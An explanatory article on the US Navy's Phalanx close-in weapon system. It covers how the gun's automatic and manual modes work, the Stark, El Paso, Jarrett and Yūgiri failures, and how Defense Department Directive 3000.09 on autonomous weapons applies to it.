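# Phalanx: an automatic ship-defence gun and the debate over autonomous weapons

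## How Phalanx works and what its crew controls

Phalanx, which the US Navy designates Mk 15, is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles and aircraft at very short range. It is a close-in weapon system (CIWS, pronounced "sea-whiz"), used against threats that have passed the ship's outer defences. Each mount weighs about six tonnes and carries a six-barrel 20 mm Gatling gun, a search radar, a tracking radar and the computer that links them. General Dynamics designed Phalanx, and Raytheon now builds it. *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a data sheet from General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, which makes the Gatling gun, puts production at more than 850 systems for 24 nations.

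Unlike most naval guns, which fire only when someone gives the order, Phalanx has an automatic mode in which it searches, selects a target and fires with no further human command. It applies fixed rules to radar data, using 1970s methods and no machine learning. Because Phalanx has been in service since 1980 and fits common definitions of an autonomous weapon, both supporters and critics of such weapons use it in their arguments.

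### An answer to the sea-skimming missile

In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. Until then, according to a former sailor's essay on NavWeaps, a reference site for naval weapons, fleets had built their air defences against piloted aircraft. Now they also had to stop small, fast, low-flying missiles that even small countries could afford. The curve of the earth hides a wave-skimming missile until it is close. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of the U.S. Navy's radar training course *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), puts the time from first detecting an anti-ship cruise missile to engaging it at less than a minute. This is why the defence was automated. Kunstmann (2025), writing for a Navy weapons centre in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, says the Navy wanted responses faster than a human can react.

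The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) dates the proposal to 1968. The Navy tried a prototype aboard USS King in 1973. In 1975 it put another on a hulk, the former destroyer Alfred A. Cunningham, and fired several kinds of missile at the ship. The trial staff knew the missiles were coming, and the gun destroyed all of them before they arrived. Operational tests aboard USS Bigelow followed in 1977, some of them under heavy jamming and with islands in the background. Production began in 1978 with 23 systems for the US Navy and 14 for foreign buyers. NavWeaps names the carrier Coral Sea as the first ship to take Phalanx into service, in 1980. The Federation of American Scientists' page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* also gives 1980 but names the carrier USS America.

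### One engagement, step by step

Suppose the gun is loaded and the crew have selected automatic mode. The search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it sweeps each bearing every two-thirds of a second. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second moves 200 metres in that time. According to the NavWeaps essay, the radar detects an inbound missile at about ten nautical miles (18.5 km). The computer combines successive detections into a track, then checks the track's range, heading and speed against the threat criteria that separate targets from other contacts. It assigns a priority to each contact that meets the criteria. The system can process up to six threats at a time.

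The tracking radar locks on when the target is about five miles away. It covers a much smaller patch of sky than the search radar and measures the target's position far more precisely. In the latest version, the mount turns to face the target at up to 115 degrees a second, so a quarter turn takes about a second.

The gun opens fire at about two miles, or at the range the software has calculated for that target. Its rounds are solid penetrators, originally made of depleted uranium and now of tungsten, and they leave the barrel at 1,113 metres a second. They contain no explosive, so they must hit the target to damage it.

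The aim therefore has to be very good, or the system has to correct it very fast. Phalanx's main technical advance was fast correction, using a method engineers call closed-loop spotting. The tracking radar follows both the missile and the stream of outgoing rounds. The computer calculates how far the stream is passing from the target, shifts the gun to close the gap, and repeats the measurement while the gun keeps firing. The same correction works whether the error came from a worn barrel or a target that turned, because either one produces a gap the radar can measure. The gun also scatters its rounds slightly on purpose to cover any remaining pointing error, according to the National Research Council.

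The computer also uses radar to determine when to stop firing. If the target disappears from radar because it has blown up or hit the sea, the computer records a "hard kill". If the target's speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up, it records a "soft kill". The mount then turns to the next threat or resumes searching. Debris can make this test fail. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx fired again at a drone that was already falling, and its rounds killed an officer on another ship.

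### What the threat criteria test and what they leave out

NavWeaps lists three criteria for a contact. It must be getting closer, as the computer discards anything outbound. Its heading and speed must allow it to hit the ship, either directly or after a turn, so a missile pointing slightly wide can still meet this criterion. Its speed must also lie between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can adjust.

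The three tests use only an object's position and motion, so they cannot establish what it is, who launched it or whether anyone is aboard. Phalanx does not read identification friend or foe (IFF), the radio system by which friendly aircraft and ships identify themselves. A friendly jet flying towards the ship at a missile's speed would pass all three tests.

The evidence for these details is decent but second-hand. A former sailor wrote the essay, and no public Navy manual listing the criteria has turned up. The training course states that the computer program determines the threat in automatic mode, but it does not give the tests or discuss IFF in connection with Phalanx.

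The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* covers remarks by Glenn Brindel, captain of the frigate USS Stark, just after Iraqi missiles struck the ship in May 1987. He told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. His worry makes sense because Phalanx cannot identify friendly aircraft. Industry sources disputed his reasoning in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, saying that in any mode a crew could set the system to look only for certain things, such as an object moving at the speed of a rocket. This is consistent with Phalanx's adjustable speed limits, but it does not fully answer Brindel's concern. The Navy's training text gives Mach 0.9 as the speed of a subsonic anti-ship missile, and many military jets can also fly that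 fast.

On many ships the mount is now connected to other combat systems. The National Research Council calls the original system "completely autonomous" and says it was later integrated with some versions of Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers, and with the Ship Self-Defense System, a network for ships without Aegis. That network combines IFF replies with radar tracks when it sorts threats and assigns weapons. FAS reports that one later upgrade lets the ship's command system control the mount's mode and firing doctrine. On a ship with this network, a friendly identification can therefore affect whether the mount fires, provided that the mount is taking its targets from the network rather than from its own radar.

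### Modes, panels and the people at them

In automatic mode, the computer runs the whole engagement, from search to kill assessment. In manual mode, it still finds the contact, tracks it, tests it against the criteria and shows a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator only has to give the command to fire. The word "manual" is slightly misleading, since nobody aims the gun by hand. But the operator can use information that the mount doesn't receive, such as an IFF reply on another console or a radio call from a pilot. In standby mode, Phalanx has power but will not engage until the crew changes its setting.

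The crew can run the system from either of two panels. The remote control panel is in the combat information center, the room that houses the ship's radar displays and weapon controls. The local control panel is close to the gun and, according to NavWeaps, is for operational checks. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, from another Navy manual, lists the same two panels and the same choice of automatic or manual operation against air targets.

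The best public evidence on who may change the setting is the Navy's 1987 investigation of the Stark attack, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act. An enlisted fire control technician operated Phalanx from the combat information center and was also responsible for a fire-control radar. The tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons when the captain is elsewhere, was in charge of the room. Investigators found that neither this officer nor the senior technician on watch had switched Phalanx from standby to manual, which implies that either could have done so. Other ships may divide the authority differently.

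The crew can set the mode and the speed limits beforehand, and FAS also lists a choice between continuous fire and bursts of 60 or 100 rounds. Stops in the software and the mount prevent the gun from firing into the ship's own structure. None of these settings selects a particular target. In automatic mode, the crew authorise fire at anything that moves in a certain way within the engagement envelope, the space around the ship in which Phalanx can track and fire. The authorisation holds until somebody changes the setting.

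The operator can stop an engagement with a manual override that makes the system drop the target. The override is most useful before the gun fires. After that, the gun fires another 50 or 75 rounds, depending on the rate of fire, for each second the operator hesitates.

Writers on autonomous weapons describe the operator's position in terms of a loop, meaning the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires, on the loop if the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if nobody can intervene. Manual mode keeps the operator in the loop. Automatic mode puts the operator on the loop if someone is at the panel and has time to act, but neither is guaranteed. These terms don't apply to standby, because the weapon cannot engage at all in that mode. The Stark's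 Phalanx was in standby when the missiles hit, and its operator had left the room some twenty minutes earlier. If the gun had been in automatic mode, the operator's absence would have left a human out of the loop.

### From Block 0 to Block 1B, and ashore

The Navy calls successive versions "Blocks". The original, Block 0, held 989 rounds and fired 3,000 a minute. Block 1 (1988) held 1,550 rounds and could search all the way up to the vertical for diving missiles. An upgrade to Block 1 raised its rate of fire to 4,500 rounds a minute. Block 1A added a new computer to handle manoeuvring targets. In all these versions, the operator was making decisions about fast objects in the air.

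Block 1B, which the U.S. Navy evaluated in 1999 and made operational on its first ship in 2000, added an infrared camera on the side of the mount, a video tracker and a surface mode for small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. Speed is little help in telling such contacts apart, since an attacker's motorboat and a fisherman's may move alike. The operator identifies the target from the camera's thermal picture, which is available day and night. According to a U.S. Navy fact file, Phalanx engages missiles and aircraft automatically, while Block 1B uses a "man-in-the-loop" system against threats in coastal waters. The camera also helps the radar against missiles, so adding it did not slow automatic engagements. The Navy has since upgraded all its mounts to Block 1B.

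The US Army took a land version, C-RAM (Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar), to Iraq in 2005 to protect bases from rockets and mortar rounds. Its explosive rounds destroy themselves in flight if they miss, so they don't land live on people nearby. NavWeaps reports that by 2008 a Raytheon spokesman had credited it with defeating 105 attacks.

### The time budget

How useful these controls are depends on how many seconds the crew have. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little under Mach 0.9, covers 8 km in about 27 seconds and the last 1.5 km in 5. The table shows the times for the distances that NavWeaps gives, both at this speed and for a missile at Mach 2, which the Navy's training text treats as a normal threat.

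| Point in the engagement | Distance | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at Mach 2 (680 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar picks up the missile | 18.5 km | 62 s | 27 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 s | 14 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 s | 5 s |
| Maximum effective range of the gun | 1.5 km | 5 s | 2 s |

Phalanx opens fire about 19 seconds after lock-on against the slower missile and about 8 seconds after lock-on against the faster one. In that time, the operator can check another console, ask a question or use the override. In manual mode, if the operator takes three seconds to act on "recommend fire", the slower missile comes 900 m closer and the faster one 2 km closer.

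Published ranges differ and are hard to reconcile. The National Research Council gives 5 km down to 300 m, while FAS lists the range as classified. NavWeaps lists Block 1 as engaging at 4,000 yards (about 3.6 km) but gives its standard round a maximum effective range of 1,625 yards (1.5 km). Ignoring air drag, rounds fired at a 300 m/s missile 3.7 km away would meet it about 2.9 km out, nearly twice that effective range. The first rounds may mainly serve to correct the aim, or the figures may describe different ammunition. The times in the table are best treated as rough estimates.

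Ammunition is limited as well. At 75 rounds a second, a full magazine of 1,550 lasts about 21 seconds, enough for seven to ten bursts of two or three seconds. Reloading takes a little under five minutes in later versions, and a missile at 300 m/s travels almost 90 km in that time, so the crew have to defend against an attack with the rounds already loaded. The gun may also be out of service, and NavWeaps cites Navy readiness data that put Phalanx's availability at only 72 to 81 per cent in fiscal years 1997 to 1999.

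The destroyer USS Gravely tested this budget in the Red Sea on 30 January 2024, when the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, fired an anti-ship cruise missile. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) reports that a senior defence official confirmed the ship's Phalanx shot the missile down within that nautical mile. In *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* (Lendon), Carl Schuster, a former Navy captain, estimates that the missile was flying at about 600 mph (268 m/s) and was some 4 seconds from impact when a burst of 2 to 3 seconds destroyed it. A missile at that speed covers a statute mile in 6 seconds, so these estimates are consistent if the gun began to fire when the missile was a mile away. A burst of that length would have used between 150 and 225 rounds, or about a tenth to a seventh of a full magazine.

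Destroyers had intercepted earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, officials said in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At eight miles, the Gravely's crew would have had 48 seconds left. The official who spoke to Ziezulewicz declined to explain why the ship had to rely on its last defence. The engagement is good evidence that the gun can stop a real missile in the time available. But the press accounts do not identify the mode the crew had selected, so the engagement cannot show whether a person gave the order to fire. Even after a kill at such close range, Schuster estimated, about 2 per cent of the debris from a subsonic missile might still reach the ship, and up to 70 per cent from a supersonic or ballistic one.

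Confirmed Phalanx engagements from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, despite heavy fighting at sea. The destroyer USS Spruance destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on its 2026 deployment to the Middle East, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). That total covers all the ship's weapons, and a destroyer normally tries its longer-range missiles first, so Phalanx may not have fired at any of them.

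## Four failures, from USS Stark in 1987 to the Yūgiri in 1996

The deadliest of the four failures happened on USS Stark, whose Phalanx never fired. In the three later accidents, the gun fired and hit a friendly ship or aircraft. All four happened before the Navy added a camera to the mount, so the system gave its operators only radar data.

### USS Stark: a gun left in standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987 the frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters in the central Persian Gulf, outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. The United States was neutral in their war. An Iraqi Mirage fighter was flying south over the Gulf, and a US radar aircraft had been reporting its position for about an hour. Such flights were routine. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Iraq had flown 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships. Glenn Brindel, the Stark's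 captain, told the Los Angeles Times and other reporters that the rules then in force treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. In a briefing for the ship, staff officers had nevertheless warned that an indiscriminate attack was a real danger.

The U.S. Navy investigation reconstructed the minutes before the missiles hit. At about 21:03, with the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it a warning, and the tactical action officer said to wait. At 21:05 the aircraft turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information center noticed. The pilot fired one Exocet missile at about 21:07 and another a minute later. The ship sent its first radio warning at 21:08. Both missiles hit at about 21:09, 20 to 30 seconds apart. The first did not explode, but its unburnt propellant set fire to the crew's quarters. The second exploded. Thirty-seven sailors died, and the Navy's first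 estimate for the repairs was $142 million.

The first missile flew about 22.5 nautical miles, which takes an Exocet a little over two minutes. Phalanx needs only about the last 30 seconds of that, from lock-on to impact, but it stayed in standby throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 with the permission of the senior fire control technician, who at 21:04 sent a seaman to fetch the operator. Three days after the attack, Brindel said the crew had been switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit. The investigators, who took testimony from the people in the room, found that nobody had moved it out of standby.

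Changing the mode might not have been enough, because of the ship's heading. Frigates of this class carry Phalanx on the hangar roof, facing aft. According to published specifications, the mount can swing 150 degrees to either side, leaving a blind zone that extends 30 degrees to each side of the bow. The missiles came from almost exactly 30 degrees left of the bow. Turning 30 degrees to the right would have put them well inside the gun's arc, but the Stark held its course from when its radar detected the aircraft until the second missile hit.

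The gun's condition was also in doubt. It had intermittently failed one of its operability tests because of a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures the barrels' elevation. Brindel knew of the problem but did not report it. His combat systems officer had told him the gun would work in "battle short", a setting that bypasses protective shutdowns, and a replacement part was on order. The crew had not test-fired the gun since 22 March, eight weeks earlier, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. Investigators did not conclude that the gun would have failed that night.

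The House Armed Services Committee ran a separate inquiry, which produced the *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987). Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), which reprints news coverage from the period, quotes its conclusion that the crew could not have ruled out a hit but could have made one less likely. The committee's chairman, Les Aspin, said they could have warned the pilot much sooner and turned the ship broadside to the Mirage. The Navy's inquiry is the better source on what happened inside the combat information center, because the officers under investigation, on their lawyers' advice, made no statements to the House staff. News coverage quoted its declassified version as describing a "total collapse" of the ship's defences. Brindel and the tactical action officer received reprimands and left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times'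 *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, although a Navy review had recommended courts-martial.

Supporters of automation can fairly cite the Stark, which needed a faster defence than its crew supplied. But the crew could also have used Phalanx in manual mode, which would have left the decision to fire to a person and met Brindel's worry about shooting at friendly aircraft. Three days before the attack, an alert crew on the destroyer USS Coontz had responded to an approaching Mirage by radioing the pilot, turning the ship broadside, putting a missile on the launcher and arming the decoys. The U.S. Naval Institute concludes that Phalanx might have stopped both Exocets if the Stark's crew had put it in automatic and turned the ship.

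### USS El Paso: a second burst at a falling drone

Phalanx had already been involved in a death during an exercise in February 1983, when the frigate USS Antrim shot down a target drone at close range. The debris bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

In October 1989 the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a drone during an exercise with the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima, about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. The gun hit the drone, but as the wreck fell towards the sea, the system treated it as a continuing threat and fired at it again. Rounds struck the Iwo Jima's bridge, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, 32, and injuring a petty officer.

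The computer can fail to count a falling drone as destroyed, because the drone is still on the radar and, if it was flying at the ship when the rounds hit, its momentum keeps carrying it closer. As the gun follows the drone down, its line of fire drops from above nearby ships to the height of a ship's bridge.

Published figures put the gun's maximum range at about 5.5 km, more than three times its effective range. The naval rounds do not destroy themselves if they miss, so they remain dangerous well beyond the effective range. The stops that limit the gun's movement protect only the ship that carries it. The people running the exercise were responsible for keeping other ships out of the line of fire, and the Iwo Jima was close enough for the rounds to reach it.

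The second burst suggests that the gun was in automatic mode, but public accounts do not confirm this or include an official finding on the cause. The Navy said at the time only that objects fired from the El Paso's Phalanx had struck two people.

### USS Jarrett: a burst at a decoy cloud

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions on Faylakah Island, off Kuwait. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles to its left. Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile from the shore, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down with a missile. At some point that day the Missouri released chaff, bundles of radar-reflecting material that form a decoy cloud. The Jarrett's Phalanx fired at the cloud and hit the battleship.

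*TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, published on GulfLINK, a Defense Department website on Gulf War illnesses, says Phalanx was in "the automatic engagement mode" and attributes the burst to a malfunction, without naming the part or program that failed. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds had struck the ship. They had lost most of their energy by then, so three left only dents, while one went through thin metal and across a guest berth. This account of the damage rests largely on the officer's memory. GulfLINK mentions no casualties.

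GulfLINK places the burst during the Silkworm attack, but The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, after the Gloucester had left. In The War Zone's version, another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably coming. The Missouri released chaff, which fell between the two American ships, and the Jarrett's gun, already set to engage automatically, locked on to the chaff. During the real attack, according to The War Zone, the missile had stayed outside the range of the Jarrett's Phalanx. The Missouri's crew had switched the battleship's four mounts from standby to automatic, but none fired.

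The War Zone's version is more detailed and accounts for the Jarrett not firing during the Silkworm attack. If it is right, the gun was in automatic mode to defend the Jarrett against a missile that did not exist. The gun was in automatic mode in both versions, so of the four failures, this is the clearest case of Phalanx choosing a wrong target without a human command to fire.

It is harder to explain why the computer accepted chaff as a target. Chaff drifts with the wind, so the minimum speed in the threat criteria should normally exclude it. The crew may have set that limit very low, the radar may have jumped between separate clouds and produced a false speed, or a component may have failed, as the word "malfunctioned" implies. The public record does not show whether the equipment was faulty or the rules were too loose.

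### The Yūgiri: shooting down the aircraft that towed the target

On 4 June 1996, during the multinational RIMPAC exercise, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising with its Phalanx about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. An American A-6E Intruder, a two-seat attack aircraft from the carrier USS Independence, was towing the target. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the jet approached from the ship's left in clear weather, at 700 feet and 340 knots (175 metres a second). The crew were supposed to identify the jet before finding and engaging the target behind it. Instead the gun, firing 50 rounds a second, hit the jet. Its engines caught fire, its hydraulics failed and it began to spin.

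Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yūgiri picked them up within minutes. The pilot, Lieutenant Commander William Royster, needed surgery for cuts to the face. The bombardier-navigator, Lieutenant Keith Douglas, had only grazes and soon returned to duty. US and Japanese officials stopped the ships from using live ammunition during the investigation.

#### The length of the tow

The exercise relied on distance to keep the aircraft safe. The target was about two metres long and made of radar-reflecting material so that the gun could find it easily. It had to fly at the aircraft's speed and along the same path, so no speed limits could have let the gun engage the target but not the jet. The heading test could not distinguish them on the approach either. The crew had to rely on the gap between the target and the jet, and published figures for that gap differ enormously.

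US officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet. An early report, The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996), gives a cable length of at least 2 miles. Toshinori Yanagiya, the Japanese defence official responsible for training, said it was about 100 metres. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), which is user-written and therefore weaker evidence, gives 5.5 to 6 km. The table shows what each figure would mean if the aircraft flew straight over the ship and the gun opened fire on the target at its usual range of about 3.7 km.

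| Length of tow | Time between aircraft and target | Aircraft's position when the target is 3.7 km from the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.6 s | 3.6 km away and still approaching |
| 3.2 km (2 miles) | 18 s | 0.5 km away and still approaching |
| 4.0 km (2.5 miles) | 23 s | 0.3 km past the ship |
| 5.5–6 km | 31–34 s | 1.8–2.3 km past the ship |

The procedure makes sense with the tow that US officials described. The jet passes over the ship, the crew confirm that it has gone by, and the target comes into range a few seconds later. With a 100-metre tow it would have been reckless, because the gun would have had to fire past an approaching aircraft to reach the target behind it. The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* notes that aircraft tow such targets as much as three miles behind them. The American figure is much more likely to be right, both for these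 reasons and because the US Navy supplied the aircraft.

A long tow makes the timing of the order critical. The jet needed about 21 seconds to cover the last 3.7 km to the ship. During that time it was closer and larger than the target it was towing and would arrive first, and the threat criteria did not distinguish between the two. An order given about 20 seconds too early would let the gun fire at the jet.

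#### From a mechanical fault to an order

Japanese officials at first suspected that the Phalanx had malfunctioned. In The Spokesman-Review's *War-Game Accident Downs Plane*, navy official Tensuke Kobayashi said that mechanical trouble might have made the gun fire when it was not meant to. Other defence officials told reporters that the American-made gun was supposed to be programmed not to hit the plane, and that something had gone wrong. They did not explain how such a program would have worked. Restricting the directions in which the gun could fire might have helped, although limits on speed could not have.

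Japan's Defense Agency blamed human error in its investigation, released on 23 October 1996. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996), it concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone had contacted the US aircraft to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake. The agency had not yet decided on their punishment. The US Navy had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier, when the cruiser USS Lake Erie accidentally fired two Phalanx rounds from its berth at Pearl Harbor during a circuit test. Investigators found that the crew had not properly carried out the inspections meant to reveal live rounds in the gun.

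An early order explains why the gun fired, but not why it was tracking the aircraft. One account is that the radar locked on to the Intruder from the start. The other is that it found the target first and then followed the tow cable up to the jet.

The cable explanation is most plausible with a short tow, where the aircraft and target are close enough for a radar to shift from one to the other. With a 4 km tow, the radar would have had to follow a thin cable for farther than the range at which the gun usually opens fire. By the time the target was near enough to engage, the jet would have been passing the ship or moving away, and the threat criteria exclude contacts that are moving away.

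A direct lock is the better explanation because it needs no such chain of events, although no published radar record confirms it. The jet came into range first, reflected more radar energy than a two-metre target and met the same criteria. A direct lock also fits the official finding, because checking the aircraft's position would have shown that it was still in front of the gun. The Aviation Safety Network reports that the mount on the ship's left side fired, and the jet was approaching from the left. It crashed on the right, which is consistent with a hit on the way in, because an aircraft hit 1.5 km out would have reached the ship in under nine seconds.

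#### Whether the engagement was autonomous

Calling this an autonomous shootdown is misleading, because an officer gave the order to fire. The published summary of the investigation does not give the gun's mode. If it was in manual, the operator pressed the button in response to the order, and a human in the loop approved the engagement. If the order was to put the gun into automatic, the computer fired by itself, but only because the officer had given that order too early.

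In both versions the computer picked out the aircraft and a person decided when the weapon could shoot. Manual mode protects a friendly aircraft only if the person giving the order checks what the gun is tracking, because the jet would have triggered a "recommend fire" signal as easily as the target. A radio call could have provided the information needed to save the jet, and the weather was clear enough to see it from the ship. The gunnery officer gave the order without waiting for that call, and the captain did not stop it.

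### Four causes

More human control would have helped in some of these cases but not others. The Stark's crew had time to act but left the gun in a setting that prevented it from firing. Either manual or automatic mode would have given them a better chance. On the Jarrett, the gun failed to distinguish chaff from a missile, because of either its threat criteria or a fault in applying them. Manual mode could have prevented that burst if the operator had known that the Missouri was releasing decoys.

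The El Paso's gun was aiming at its intended target, and the harm occurred because the Iwo Jima was near the line of fire. An operator could have withheld the second burst, but keeping the Iwo Jima out of range would have protected it whatever mode the gun was in. On the Yūgiri, the immediate cause was a human order. The gun's criteria could not distinguish the jet from its target there either, so the exercise depended on an officer waiting until the jet had passed.

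## How US policy on autonomous weapons treats Phalanx

Phalanx had been in service for 32 years when the US Defense Department issued its first policy on weapons that select their own targets, Directive 3000.09. In automatic mode, the gun fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system. Most such weapons need extra review, but the directive exempts Phalanx under a provision for defending ships and bases against fast attacks.

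### What the directive requires

The US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. The latest public version dates from 2023. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". The 2012 wording is almost identical.

This definition depends on what the operator still has to do, not on the technology the weapon uses. The CSIS think-tank paper *Defining Autonomy* calls the definition functional rather than physical. A defence official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI. Phalanx can therefore qualify as an autonomous weapon even though it uses fixed rules and 1970s methods.

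Under the 2023 version of the policy, Phalanx is autonomous in automatic mode, because the crew's choice of that mode does not count as selecting targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and each group must be discrete, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft. In automatic mode, Phalanx engages anything that closes on the ship within certain speed limits, which is a general class of targets rather than a discrete group. Manual mode is semi-autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise targets as long as an operator decides which ones to engage.

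US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the government has called the word flexible, and judgment means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, not necessarily manual control. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. This criticism is fair, because such a loose standard is easy to meet.

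Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, uses Phalanx in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) to show how a weapon can meet the directive's requirement for human judgment. In his account, a commander exercises judgment by authorising the system to protect the ship, and an operator does so by switching it to automatic when there are too many threats for a person to handle. Both decisions come before the computer picks a target. These decisions did not prevent the USS Jarrett's Phalanx from firing at a decoy cloud in 1991.

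The policy also requires the forces to test each weapon in realistic conditions and train its operators. The controls must show clearly what the operator has to do and what the system will do. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt for further input.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive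 the review in urgent cases, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the department must now notify Congress of any waiver.

The review may rarely have happened. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one.

### The local-defence exemption in 2012 and 2023

The directive exempts four kinds of use from senior review. One exemption covers purely semi-autonomous weapons, and another covers autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment. The other two cover defensive weapons under human supervision. The 2012 version had only one such exemption. The 2023 version rewrote it and added a second for uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

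| Condition | 2012: local defence | 2023: local defence | 2023: uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Human-supervised | Operator-supervised | Operator-supervised |
| Targets | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| Type of attack | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" | No condition |
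| What the weapon defends | Crewed installations and, from on board, crewed platforms | Installations and platforms with people on them, including by a networked weapon located elsewhere | Remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations |

Networked defence makes little difference to Phalanx, whose range is too short to protect much beyond its own ship. The exemption added in 2023 could matter more. It would let the Navy put a Phalanx in automatic mode on a crewless ship without the senior approval that the 2012 wording required, provided that an operator could supervise the gun from elsewhere and that it fired only at materiel.

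The obvious argument for the original exemption is that people aboard might die in the seconds needed to ask permission, which does not apply to a ship with nobody aboard. The practical case for the extension is that a remote operator may react too slowly to save the vessel, especially over a poor connection. But an operator who loses the connection also cannot stop the gun, and the exemption requires that the operator be able to stop it. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to select their own targets when communications failed, but the 2023 version drops that sentence.

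### Phalanx against each condition

The review never applied to the original Phalanx because the Navy had fielded it long before 2012. The exemption matters for upgrades and new uses. A modified version of an old autonomous weapon needs senior review unless its intended use is exempt, and commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exempt uses.

#### Supervision

An operator-supervised weapon must let its operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails. Phalanx has a manual override, so its design meets at least the first part of this definition, the ability to stop an engagement. The override may come too late, however, because a burst may end before an operator notices a mistake and reacts. The definition also concerns what the weapon allows an operator to do, so it does not by itself require anyone to be at the panel.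 A particular ship may therefore provide much less supervision than the term suggests.

#### Local defence of a crewed platform

The directive does not define "local defense", but Phalanx would fit any reasonable definition because it opens fire at about 3.7 km and protects the ship that carries it. That ship has a crew, so Phalanx also meets the condition about people on board. C-RAM, the land version, can qualify under the provision for static defence of installations.

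#### Time pressure

An attack has to be time-critical or a saturation attack, so a single fast missile is enough. The directive does not define "time-critical", but a missile that arrives within about a minute of detection should qualify.

The exemption depends on the weapon's intended use. The crew do not have to confirm that an attack is under way before they select automatic mode, and the directive does not limit how long they may leave the gun in it. Under the current policy, Phalanx would have remained exempt even after the Jarrett's gun fired at chaff in 1991, because the crew had set it to automatic to stop missiles.

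#### Kind of target

Missiles and drones are clearly materiel, but Phalanx may also fire at a crewed aircraft, because its threat criteria cannot establish whether a target has anyone aboard.

Horowitz explains the exemption more simply, writing that Phalanx needs no senior review because it is "purely defensive". His explanation is good evidence of how the department understood its policy, but the exemption is narrower than his phrase suggests, because it would not cover a purely defensive gun that selected people as targets.

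### Crewed aircraft and small boats

Neither version of the exemption mentions equipment with a person inside it, such as a piloted jet. The 2023 directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to the department's military dictionary. In ordinary military usage, the word means equipment, including aircraft and ships.

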